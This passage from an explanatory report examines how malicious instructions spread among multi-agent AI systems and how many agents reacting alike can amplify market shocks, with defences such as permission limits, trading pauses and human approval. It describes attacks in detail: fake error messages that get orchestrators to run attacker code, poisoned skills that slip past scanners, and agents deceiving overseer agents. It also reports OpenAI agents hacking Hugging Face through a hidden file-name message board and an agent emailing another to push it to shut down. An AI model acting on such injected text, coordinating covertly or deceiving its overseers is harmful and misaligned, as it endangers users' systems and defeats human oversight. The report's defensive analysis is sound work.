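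In the AgentDojo tests, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would refuse every attack the software referred to them, and counted those attacks as stopped. An attacker can't prevent the approval prompt from appearing, because the labels trigger it, but may be able to influence the text the user reads before answering. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the approval prompt should show where the data came from, using labels that an attacker can't change, but they leave its design to future work.

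## Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent

Rules that protect a single agent can fail when that agent passes text to another, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found when they connected three CaMeL agents. In a typical multi-agent system, an orchestrator decides each step based on reports from sub-agents that browse the web, read files or run code. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that content read by one sub-agent could make the orchestrator send work to another that the user never meant to involve.

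### A false error message

Suppose the traveller asks such a system to show her a booking confirmation from a hotel. The orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent. An attacker has put a fake error message in the file, claiming that it can't be displayed and must be run as a program instead. The file-reading agent reports the error, so the orchestrator hands the file to an agent that runs code, and the attacker's program starts on her computer.

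Triedman and colleagues tested this kind of attack on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In the main test, a web page led the system to download and run a file that would have given an attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers made 60 attempts with each combination of set-up and model.

| Set-up | Success with GPT-4o | Lowest and highest rate among the models tested | Ordinary prompt injection |
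|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 33% and 88% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 38% and 98% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 60% and 100% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% and 62% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 2% and 90% | 0% |

Franklin and colleagues cite this study for success rates of 58% to 90%, but that range is for GPT-4o alone. The study also tested GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, so all four models date from 2024. Its researchers left testing defences to later work.

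When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run the same kind of program, it refused 72% of the time and never complied. Its safety training stopped it from complying with direct requests but often failed when running the program looked like the way to fix an error.

When one agent refused, the others did not always stop. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added warnings to the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

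### Why agents trust each other's reports

Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as the text of a document, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent to call next. It has to act on error reports, because files sometimes go missing and websites sometimes refuse access, and a system that ignored these errors would get stuck. The orchestrator also can't check every page itself without losing much of the benefit of having sub-agents.

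The sub-agent that passes on the false error is a confused deputy. It accurately reports what it found, but the orchestrator receives the attacker's words as a report from a trusted part of the system. A filter that inspects only outside material would miss those words at this stage.

Training may make agents more likely to defer to one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used file names in a package manager as a hidden message board and shared ways to break in. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers' actions as grounds for continuing. OpenAI believes that training models to work under an orchestrator played an important role in this deference.

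Nobody had planted a trap for these agents, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the evaluations. Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged misconduct that had already begun.

### New sub-agents and split instructions

A sub-agent spawning trap gets an orchestrator to create an agent that serves the attacker. In an example from Franklin and colleagues, an agent managing a software project finds a note in the code repository that recommends creating a "Critic" agent to review the code. The note includes the critic's standing instructions, written by the attacker. The new agent has the privileges of the system that created it and might vote to approve malicious code. The orchestrator could mistake that vote for an independent second opinion.

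The evidence for this trap is indirect. Franklin and colleagues cite Triedman's experiments, but those attacks sent work to existing agents. Franklin and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how attackers could start a new agent with their own instructions.

A compositional fragment trap splits an instruction across several sources. For example, a hotel's page might tell guests to pay deposits as described in the payment note, a PDF might give an account number, and a calendar invitation might set today as the deadline. A sub-agent that reads only one of these would find nothing odd. But when the orchestrator combines the sub-agents' summaries, it has an instruction to pay the attacker today.

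For this trap, Franklin and colleagues rely on research into backdoors, hidden triggers in a model that work only when several keys appear together. That research shows that splitting a trigger can make it hard to notice, but not that harmless-looking fragments would control a model without a backdoor.

Attackers have split up harmful work in a real operation, though they ran the agents themselves instead of trapping someone else's. Anderson describes how a hacking group, GTG-1002, had Claude break a cyber-espionage campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then had Claude sub-agents carry them out. The case shows that safeguards can miss a harmful plan when they examine each part separately.

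### The infection model

A malicious message that makes each recipient pass it on could spread from one hijacked agent to many. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) modelled this much like the spread of a disease. Its simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that can process images, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the mathematics still helps to explain which defences could stop an outbreak.

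Each agent kept an album of recent images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random and made one agent in each pair the questioner. The questioner chose an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the other agent answered and added the image to its own album. The researchers altered one image so that questioners would tend to pick it and both agents would tend to produce a harmful output chosen in advance. Once the attacker had placed this image in an album, it could spread without further action from the attacker.

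Let *c*(*t*) be the share of agents carrying the image at round *t*. Let *b* be the chance that a carrier passes it to a partner without it when the carrier is the questioner, and let *g* be the chance that a carrier loses it during the round. In a large population, the expected share in the next round is

*c*(*t* + 1) = *c*(*t*) + *b* *c*(*t*)(1 − *c*(*t*))/2 − *g* *c*(*t*)

The middle term represents new carriers. A questioner carries the image with probability *c*, its partner lacks it with probability 1 − *c*, and transmission then succeeds with probability *b*. The term is halved because there is one pair for every two agents. The last term represents carriers that recover, which can catch the image again.

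Gu and colleagues count an agent as infected only if it both carries the image and behaves harmfully. If *c* is the share of agents carrying the image, and a carrier behaves harmfully with probability *a*, the infected share is *a* × *c*. The equation itself describes all carriers, including those that seem to be behaving normally.

To find out when an outbreak ends, write the change in one round as

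*c* × [*b*(1 − *c*)/2 − *g*]

The outbreak shrinks whenever the bracket is negative. Once anyone carries the image, the first term in the bracket is less than *b*/2, so if *b* is at most 2*g*, the bracket is always negative and the share falls to zero. If *b* is greater than 2*g*, a small outbreak grows until the bracket reaches zero, at *c* = 1 − 2*g*/*b*.

With *b* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.1, the long-run share is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. If *g* rises to 0.5, the image dies out because *b* is less than 2*g*, which is now 1. The table shows both cases from a starting share of 1%.

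| Round | Carriers when *g* = 0.1 | Carriers when *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.34% |
| 20 | 59% | 0.12% |
| 30 | 74% | 0.04% |

A larger population offers little protection, because the number of infected agents grows exponentially at first. If every transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, the model predicts that an image starting with one agent needs only about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million.

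In the largest simulation, almost all of the one million agents behaved harmfully at least once before the 32nd round. The researchers started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. The attack also worked when half the agents ran on a different model, though the researchers designed the image for both models. In a smaller test, ordinary prompt injections in text or in an image infected no agents.

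The model assumes that agents meet at random and that rates are constant, and neither assumption fits most real systems. For example, an orchestrator communicates with every sub-agent, so infecting it could matter far more than infecting a sub-agent. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned behaviour between agents is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that this may be partly because the ideas that would spread in practice are hard to simulate.

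### Persuasion and deception between current models

Newer experiments show more clearly how easily one agent can influence another. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent to persuade, deceive or coerce a second. In three of the five environments, the second agent was an overseer deciding whether to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report. Each submission contained a reason to reject it. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times for each pair of models and each type of influence, and compared the results with runs in which the first agent was not instructed to influence the overseer.

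Instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 19 points for persuasion and 6 for coercion. Part of the increase may come from the experiment's design, because the influencing agent could continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision.

Persuasion also involved deception. The researchers had forbidden the persuading agents to invent facts, but 57% of their conversations contained a false claim. In code reviews, some agents made claims they had no way to verify, such as which traffic a company's servers would accept, and the overseer repeated these claims as fact.

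Threats worked less well. When an overseer rejected a request after a threat, it identified the coercion 80% of the time and usually explained that the threat did not affect its decision. Smith and colleagues conclude that resistance to open pressure is little evidence of resistance to deception. This fits Triedman's results, in which a false error message succeeded where a direct request failed.

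In another environment, two agents worked as equals on AI safety research, and one secretly aimed to steer the other in an unproductive direction. As a result, the share of runs in which the second agent changed course rose by 21 percentage points. When both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose by more than 62 points.

These figures can't simply replace *b* in the infection model, because the attackers had instructions to influence their targets and each experiment went no further than one attacker and its target. An overseer that approves bad code has made a mistake, but it won't necessarily persuade other agents to do the same.

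### A live deployment with six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents more ways to affect one another. In February 2026, they ran six agents with email, lasting memory and shared channels on the messaging service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He later added days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash at first refused to follow these additions about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied in every case. On one of these days, Ash sent another agent manipulative emails to try to make the other agent shut down.

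Ash also shared the link with other agents and explained the document to them, although the researcher had not asked it to and the constitution contained no such instruction. This is the study's clearest example of how a malicious instruction could spread between agents. The researchers do not report that those agents followed the document's instructions.

In a follow-up test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told Ash to spread a false accusation about a supposedly dangerous person. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

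In a more obvious attack, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system announcement containing encoded instructions for other agents to send out their identifiers and post false information. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised the attempt to steal data and refused to publish the announcement.

Agreement between agents was not always a useful check, even when they were right. Two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. They correctly rejected the claim, but their test was to ask that same account whether its user was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same test.

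The study describes individual cases, so it gives no general rate of infection. The researchers also gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran them.

### One changed page and 26,000 agents

A malicious instruction can reach many agents without passing between them. The Hacker News (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company AIR distributed a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads and follows with roughly the authority of a user's request. AIR presented its skill as a way to build a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. It added the skill to a popular collection with about 36,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and advertised it on Instagram.

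The skill told agents to follow installation instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to Google's documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that it told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same access to steal files.

Every scanner that AIR tried had judged the skill safe. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit dated 23 April, rated it "SAFE" and described the linked site as the vendor's own. The scanners checked the files in the package but not the page that the agents would later read. Scanners have other weaknesses too. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes how it got malicious skills past several scanners. It planned and built three of its four examples in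 less than an hour.

AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. According to a Russian news report, *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»* (Antipov, 2026), the company used the email addresses it received to count agents that had followed the instructions. If so, about 26,000 agents acted on the changed page, which is more serious than 26,000 installations. But nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and AIR was promoting its own managed marketplace for skills.

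In this case, the agents all read the same page and did not infect one another, so the infection model doesn't apply. Limiting messages between agents would not have helped.

The Hacker News recommends locking each installed skill to one version, among other measures. That alone would not have stopped AIR either, because the package never changed. A company would also need to keep an approved copy of the linked page, or check the page again before each use.

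### Reducing transmission and speeding up recovery

Where agents infect one another, a defence can lower transmission (*b*), raise recovery (*g*) or do both. Neither change has to be perfect. In the earlier example, halving transmission or doubling recovery alone would leave half the agents carrying the instruction, but doing both would eventually eliminate it.

| Change | *b* | *g* | Long-run share of carriers |
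|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Transmission halved | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Recovery doubled | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0% |

These values are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *b* and *g* for a current commercial system.

One way to lower *b* is to restrict what agents can write to one another. A file-reading agent could choose from a few fixed reports, such as "opened" or "access denied", instead of repeating the file's error message, so the attacker's explanation would never reach the orchestrator. But a short list of fixed reports would also rule out some useful messages. In the *Agents of Chaos* deployment, one agent helped another download a research paper by discussing several failed attempts and suggesting a different address.

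Limits on delegated authority can work even if the false message gets through. A request to read a file should not give any sub-agent permission to run it, whatever the error message contains. The permission rules for a single agent would have to apply to the whole chain, and agents would have to keep the untrusted label on a stranger's text each time they passed it on. An orchestrator could also refuse to start sub-agents whose standing instructions came from a web page or repository.

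Clearing an agent's memory raises *g*, but the agent can receive the same instruction again. If Ash's owner had deleted the link to the constitution, another agent that had received it could have sent it back. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI unknowingly cleared the hidden message board, and the agents eventually set it up again. A reset is more likely to last if the owner clears all the affected agents at the same time and removes the original source.

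Smaller memories have mixed effects. In one of Gu's tests, reducing each agent's album from ten images to two lowered the share of agents behaving harmfully in the 16th round from 78% to 54%. Reducing it to six images raised the share to 88%. The researchers suggest that agents with ten images chose the malicious one less often because they had more images to choose from.

Detection raises *g* only if someone then isolates or cleans the affected agents. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors miss attacks split among several agents if they examine only one agent at a time. He also recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably from another family, because copies of the same model may fail in the same way.

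A monitor that checks only for harmful behaviour can also miss agents that carry a malicious instruction without acting on it. In some of Gu's failed attacks, the image kept spreading rapidly even though few of the agents carrying it produced the intended output. Safety training that makes agents refuse harmful requests could similarly reduce the visible damage while the instruction continues to reach new agents, some of which may be less likely to refuse.

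## The 2010 Flash Crash and agents that react alike

Many agents can fail at once, even if no malicious message spreads among them, when they watch the same price or read the same headline and respond in much the same way. Franklin and colleagues use the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as their main example of how such a failure can reinforce itself. US share prices collapsed that afternoon and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Language-model agents did not exist then, and regulators traced the crash to a genuine sale, not an attack.

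### A large sale and a five-second pause

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index and which trades only electronically. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their joint findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length.

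At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. It used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts but soon resold them, because they avoid large holdings. Franklin and colleagues call this a "hot-potato" effect. Each resale counted towards trading volume, so the fund's program could sell faster even if nobody wanted to keep what it sold. Other traders bought contracts and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market.

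By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The buy orders still waiting in the market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them until an auction had set a new price.

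The E-mini steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its earlier level. Many individual shares fared worse. Their falling prices had triggered stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level), and few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

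Kirilenko and colleagues examined the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classified 16 of the most active accounts as high-frequency traders. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 on sale. It sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further. But the second-by-second relationship between its holdings and prices did not change while the market was falling, which suggests that a program can take part in a crash without changing how it trades.

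Franklin and colleagues emphasise programs that reacted to one another. The trading records point at least as much to a shortage of buyers able to absorb so large a sale.

### A false report in 2013

A smaller crash three years later did start with a planted signal. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, then quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the drop briefly cut the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion.

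Other users retweeted the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) attributes the fall partly to this spread and probably also to automated trading, but doesn't measure how much of the selling came from programs. Language-model agents had no part in this crash either, but it is closer to an agent trap than the 2010 crash was, because someone put false content where readers would act on it. It remained unclear whether the hackers meant to move the market.

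### How similarity makes a small fall worse

A simple hypothetical market shows the effect of agents reacting alike. A thousand agents each hold 100 units of an asset, and the price falls by 1% for every 10,000 units sold. Each agent sells all its units once the price has fallen by a set threshold. The agents' thresholds are spread evenly between zero and 20 percentage points, so every one-point fall makes 50 more agents sell.

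Those 50 agents sell 5,000 units, which lowers the price by another half a point. An outside shock of 1% therefore leads to further falls of 0.5%, 0.25%, and so on. The total fall approaches 2%, by which time 100 agents have sold.

Now suppose the agents are more alike, and their thresholds all lie between zero and eight points. A one-point fall makes 125 agents sell 12,500 units, which lowers the price by another 1.25 points. Each fall is bigger than the last, and the selling stops only when the agents have nothing left to sell. The price is then down 11%, one point from the shock and ten from the agents' sale of 100,000 units.

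In general, let *N* be the number of agents, *h* the units each one holds, *D* the units the market absorbs per 1% fall, and *w* the range of the thresholds in percentage points. Each fall then causes another that is *r* times as large, where

*r* = *Nh* / (*Dw*)

If *r* is below 1, a shock of *s* causes a total fall of *s*/(1 − *r*), as long as this total is at most *w*. If *r* is 1 or more, every agent sells. The table shows what happens after a 1% shock as the agents become more alike.

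| Range of thresholds (*w*) | Factor (*r*) | Agents that sell | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.50 | 100 | 2% |
| 15 points | 0.67 | 200 | 3% |
| 12 points | 0.83 | 500 | 6% |
| 8 points | 1.25 | 1,000 | 11% |

Reducing the range from 20 points to 15 adds only one point to the fall, but reducing it from 15 to 12 adds three. A market can therefore become much more fragile while small shocks still look manageable. In an extreme case, every agent has a threshold of exactly five points, so a 1% shock triggers no sales, while a 5% shock makes all thousand agents sell at once. Franklin and colleagues cite research that found financial networks similarly absorb small shocks but fail badly beyond a certain point.

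Varying the agents' thresholds doesn't help much if the buyers leave. If the market absorbs only 5,000 units per 1% fall, the factor is 1 even with thresholds spread over 20 points, so all the agents sell. In 2010, far more than half of the waiting buy orders disappeared.

An attacker can set off an interdependence cascade in such a market by causing only the first fall in price, for example with a fabricated financial report, because the agents' reactions to the price then push it down further. A false headline that persuades every agent to sell is even simpler, and would immediately lower the price by 10% in the invented market.

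### Congestion and the rush for one resource

A congestion trap can work without a chain reaction. If a false notice sends hundreds of agents to book the same hotel, each may be reacting only to the notice, and the rush usually ends when the rooms are gone. A falling price, by contrast, keeps giving agents new reasons to sell. Franklin and colleagues give an example similar to the hotel rush, in which agents that collect data from the web all go to one site that seems to hold something valuable.

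Economists study crowding with the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose between two options and those in the smaller group win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) had language-model agents play it. The choices of agents running on frontier models, the most capable ones, had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 with one another, while the other agents' choices were almost unrelated. Volatility, which rises as the group swings further from an even split, was 1.00 with no frontier agents, 0.89 with one and 1.60 with six.

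One frontier agent thus steadied the group slightly, while several crowded onto the same option. But they crowded less when all the players ran on frontier models, so adding capable agents doesn't always make crowding worse.

Agents can also share a habit that an attacker could exploit. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time.

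A business in such a market can gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food or cutting its prices. A dishonest seller could also attract many customers' agents by replying quickly. Longer lists of search results didn't solve the problem, because most models still contacted only a few businesses. With 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

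The models differed much more in how they handled deception. Sellers tried fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to sellers that used prompt injections. The agents could not learn from earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues found a shared weakness that a congestion trap could use, but they did not test whether a rush of orders would overwhelm a seller.

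### Collusion through a shared signal

The planted signal in a tacit collusion trap can be an ordinary statistic. Suppose two hotels in Lisbon let agents set their prices, and each agent learns to charge a high price when an online index of room demand is above 70. Whoever controls the index can make both hotels raise their prices by publishing a false figure above 70.

A hotel could still undercut its rival, so collusion lasts only if undercutting doesn't pay. Suppose each hotel earns £1,000 a week at the high price and £600 at the low one. A hotel that undercuts earns £1,800 for one week, a gain of £800. If the other hotel's agent responds by charging the low price too, both hotels earn £400 less in each following week than they did at the high price. Two weeks of low prices cancel out the gain, and a third leaves the hotel that undercut £400 worse off. An agent can learn this from its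 own results without exchanging a message with its rival.

Franklin and colleagues cite Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) as evidence that independent pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level in this way. Those programs learned by trial and error and were not language models. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gonczarowski, Shorrer and Fish on collusion between language models. These studies support the idea that agents can collude without an agreement, but they do not show an outsider planting the signal that coordinates the agents.

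Such a trap would also be hard to prove, because honest pricing agents that follow an accurate index will raise their prices together on a busy weekend too. An investigator would have to show that someone had falsified the index.

### False identities

A Sybil attack may need only a few false identities. If ten agents vote seven to three against a proposal, an attacker who adds five false voters can change the result to eight to seven in favour.

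Franklin and colleagues cite demonstrations from 2014 and 2018 on navigation apps, which estimate traffic using reports from drivers' phones. Researchers in those demonstrations invented drivers, or "ghost riders", whose false reports could make an app send real drivers towards a single bottleneck. Each real driver follows advice that seems sensible, but together they cause a jam.

Language models may be vulnerable for a different reason. Cui and Du (2025) found that a set of false agents could push a group towards a wrong answer, because the other agents treated them as independent voices and tended to conform. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a trading program used a language model to write posts on a simulated social network. The program learned to manipulate another trader that followed the mood of the posts, which raised the program's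 profit by about 50%.

Even without faked identities, agents can create a milder version of the same problem if they think alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A person who sees ten agents agree may mistake this for ten independent judgements.

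### Simulated markets with language-model traders

Wang and Saxena ran the most direct test of a planted headline. They gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, some shares and one piece of fake bad news, and all three sold every share. The models also sold everything after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes.

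The researchers then built a simulated market whose agents followed the decisions they had measured. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In a separate test without an attacker, the agents followed a model that sells when prices fall. They deepened a crash the size of the 2010 Flash Crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

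The number 400 applies only to this simulated market. Robinhood, a US brokerage, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, but those agents may not all hold the same shares or read the same news. An attacker would need to make enough of them sell the same stock to outweigh its buyers, which is easier with a small company's stock than a large one's.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that language-model traders can also steady a market. They mixed such traders with others that traded at random. The traders received an estimate of the asset's true value, which the researchers raised from 100 to 120 and then cut to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when language-model traders made up a larger share of the market.

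The result reversed when every trader received eight false comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only language-model traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Every order had moved the price in the right direction when the comments were harmless, but with the false comments, only 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's orders did so, 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

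These comments contained both false news and an instruction to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions in what they read. The experiment also included no conflicting comments that might have made a trader doubt the claim.

Agents apparently don't follow a crowd in every setting. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that in Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. But it also describes a simulation of up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimism spread and inflated bubbles. Even agents that don't follow a crowd can make the same mistake when they all start from the same false information.

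### How far the comparison holds

Officials have started to treat agents that react alike as a practical concern. Wang and Saxena report that in mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at brokerages.

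These are warnings about what could happen. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on language-model traders, also calls flash crashes and simultaneous selling plausible risks. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between firms in a live market, so nobody can yet tell from such data how alike deployed agents are.

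The Flash Crash is good evidence that automated traders can turn one large sale into a wider collapse before people have time to intervene. It is weaker evidence about the risk of agents reacting alike, because the fund's program, the high-frequency traders and the small investors with stop-loss orders followed different rules. The 2013 tweet is a better comparison for a planted headline, though the market recovered within minutes and automated trading may have caused only part of the fall.

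The comparison also fits some tasks better than others. A chain reaction requires each agent's action to change what the other agents see. Trades do this constantly by moving share prices, and hotel bookings can do it when prices rise with demand. But if thousands of agents wrongly summarise the same false article for their users, the harm is widespread but does not grow from one round to the next. A trading pause or similar measure would not correct this kind of shared error.

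### Pauses and limits

The five-second pause in 2010 came just before the recovery. One case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but there is good reason to think it helped, because buyers could place orders while nobody could sell. The pause covered only the E-mini, though. Later that month, the SEC told Congress it was working with stock exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares.

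A trading pause may not start when agents cause a crash. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. The crashes did not occur when the agents' own software could freeze orders without first querying the language model. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described such a freeze. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked a way to shut off an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures.

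How long a trading pause should last depends on what caused the drop. Five seconds is enough for trading programs to place new orders, but a pause meant to stop a hoax has to last long enough for someone to check the story. The Associated Press and the White House needed minutes to deny the false report.

Rate limits slow the selling. In the invented market with an eight-point range, suppose each agent could sell only 10 of its 100 units without a person's approval. The factor would drop from 1.25 to 0.125, and a 1% shock would end at about 1.14%. If each agent could instead sell 10 units every minute without approval, all 100,000 units could still reach the market within ten minutes. The delay would help only if new buyers arrived during those ten minutes.

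The fund's program in 2010 already had a kind of rate limit: it aimed for 9% of recent trading volume. But volume that day was more than twice the average of the previous three days, so the limit rose as the market came under strain. A fixed limit on contracts per minute, or a rule to stop after a certain fall in price, would not have loosened as volume grew.

Hard limits on losses, enforced outside the model, also prevented the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation. In a real market, the effect of these limits would depend on what happens when an agent reaches one. A limit that blocks further orders reduces selling, but one that sells the agent's holding adds to it, and if many agents have the same limit, they will sell together. *Agentic Trading* lists simultaneous stop-loss orders among the risks for this reason.

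Regulators can also try to keep buyers in the market. *Agentic Trading* mentions rules that require certain traders to quote prices continuously. The E-mini had no such rule in 2010, so its traders were free to stop buying. These rules would increase *D* in the formula, although a firm with limited money can't keep buying indefinitely from a seller as large as the fund.

### Varied models and identity checks

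Using different models should make agents less alike, but possibly by less than a buyer would expect. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their decisions were after allowing for the asset's true value. More capable models made more similar decisions. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

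The researchers also calculated how much averaging can help. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's decisions around what the true value would justify, and ρ the average correlation between agents. The variance of the average of *N* agents is

σ² × [(1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*]

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging even a large number of these models would be about as reliable as averaging two independent ones.

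Using different models also won't help much if they all read the same false report. A firm could take its news from several sources as well, or have its software give each agent a different selling threshold or a short random delay. Different thresholds would directly widen the range *w*, even if the models were very similar.

Identity checks would make it harder for an attacker to invent hundreds of voters or drivers, because each one would have to prove that it belonged to a real person or company. But the checks would not stop a thousand legitimate agents from rushing for the same room, or two legitimate hotels from following the same false index.

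They would not have stopped the 2013 hoax either, because the message came from the Associated Press's real, verified Twitter account. Checking a second source would have been more useful, since the report never appeared on the agency's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. None of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed both checks where a report came from and looks for confirmation elsewhere. The confirmation would have to be independent, because a program that only counted mentions in 2013 would have found thousands of retweets within a minute.

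## One dangerous command shown to 1,053 reviewers

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions, such as sales above a set number of units, only helps if the person reads the request. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review such requests when they supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. The company was about to make auto mode the default on most plans. In auto mode, a separate model called a permission classifier handles most approvals in place of the user by allowing or blocking the agent's tool calls.

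### The experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers supplied by a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no harm.

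The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people instead of tracking the same people as they tired. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, that difference explains part of the drop. Approval fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of even the early group approved the command.

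The setting probably explains some of that. The testers had no files or customers to lose, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a developer working on a live system. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them read more carefully. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text and developers in its chart, which leaves some doubt about how many could recognise a dangerous shell command.

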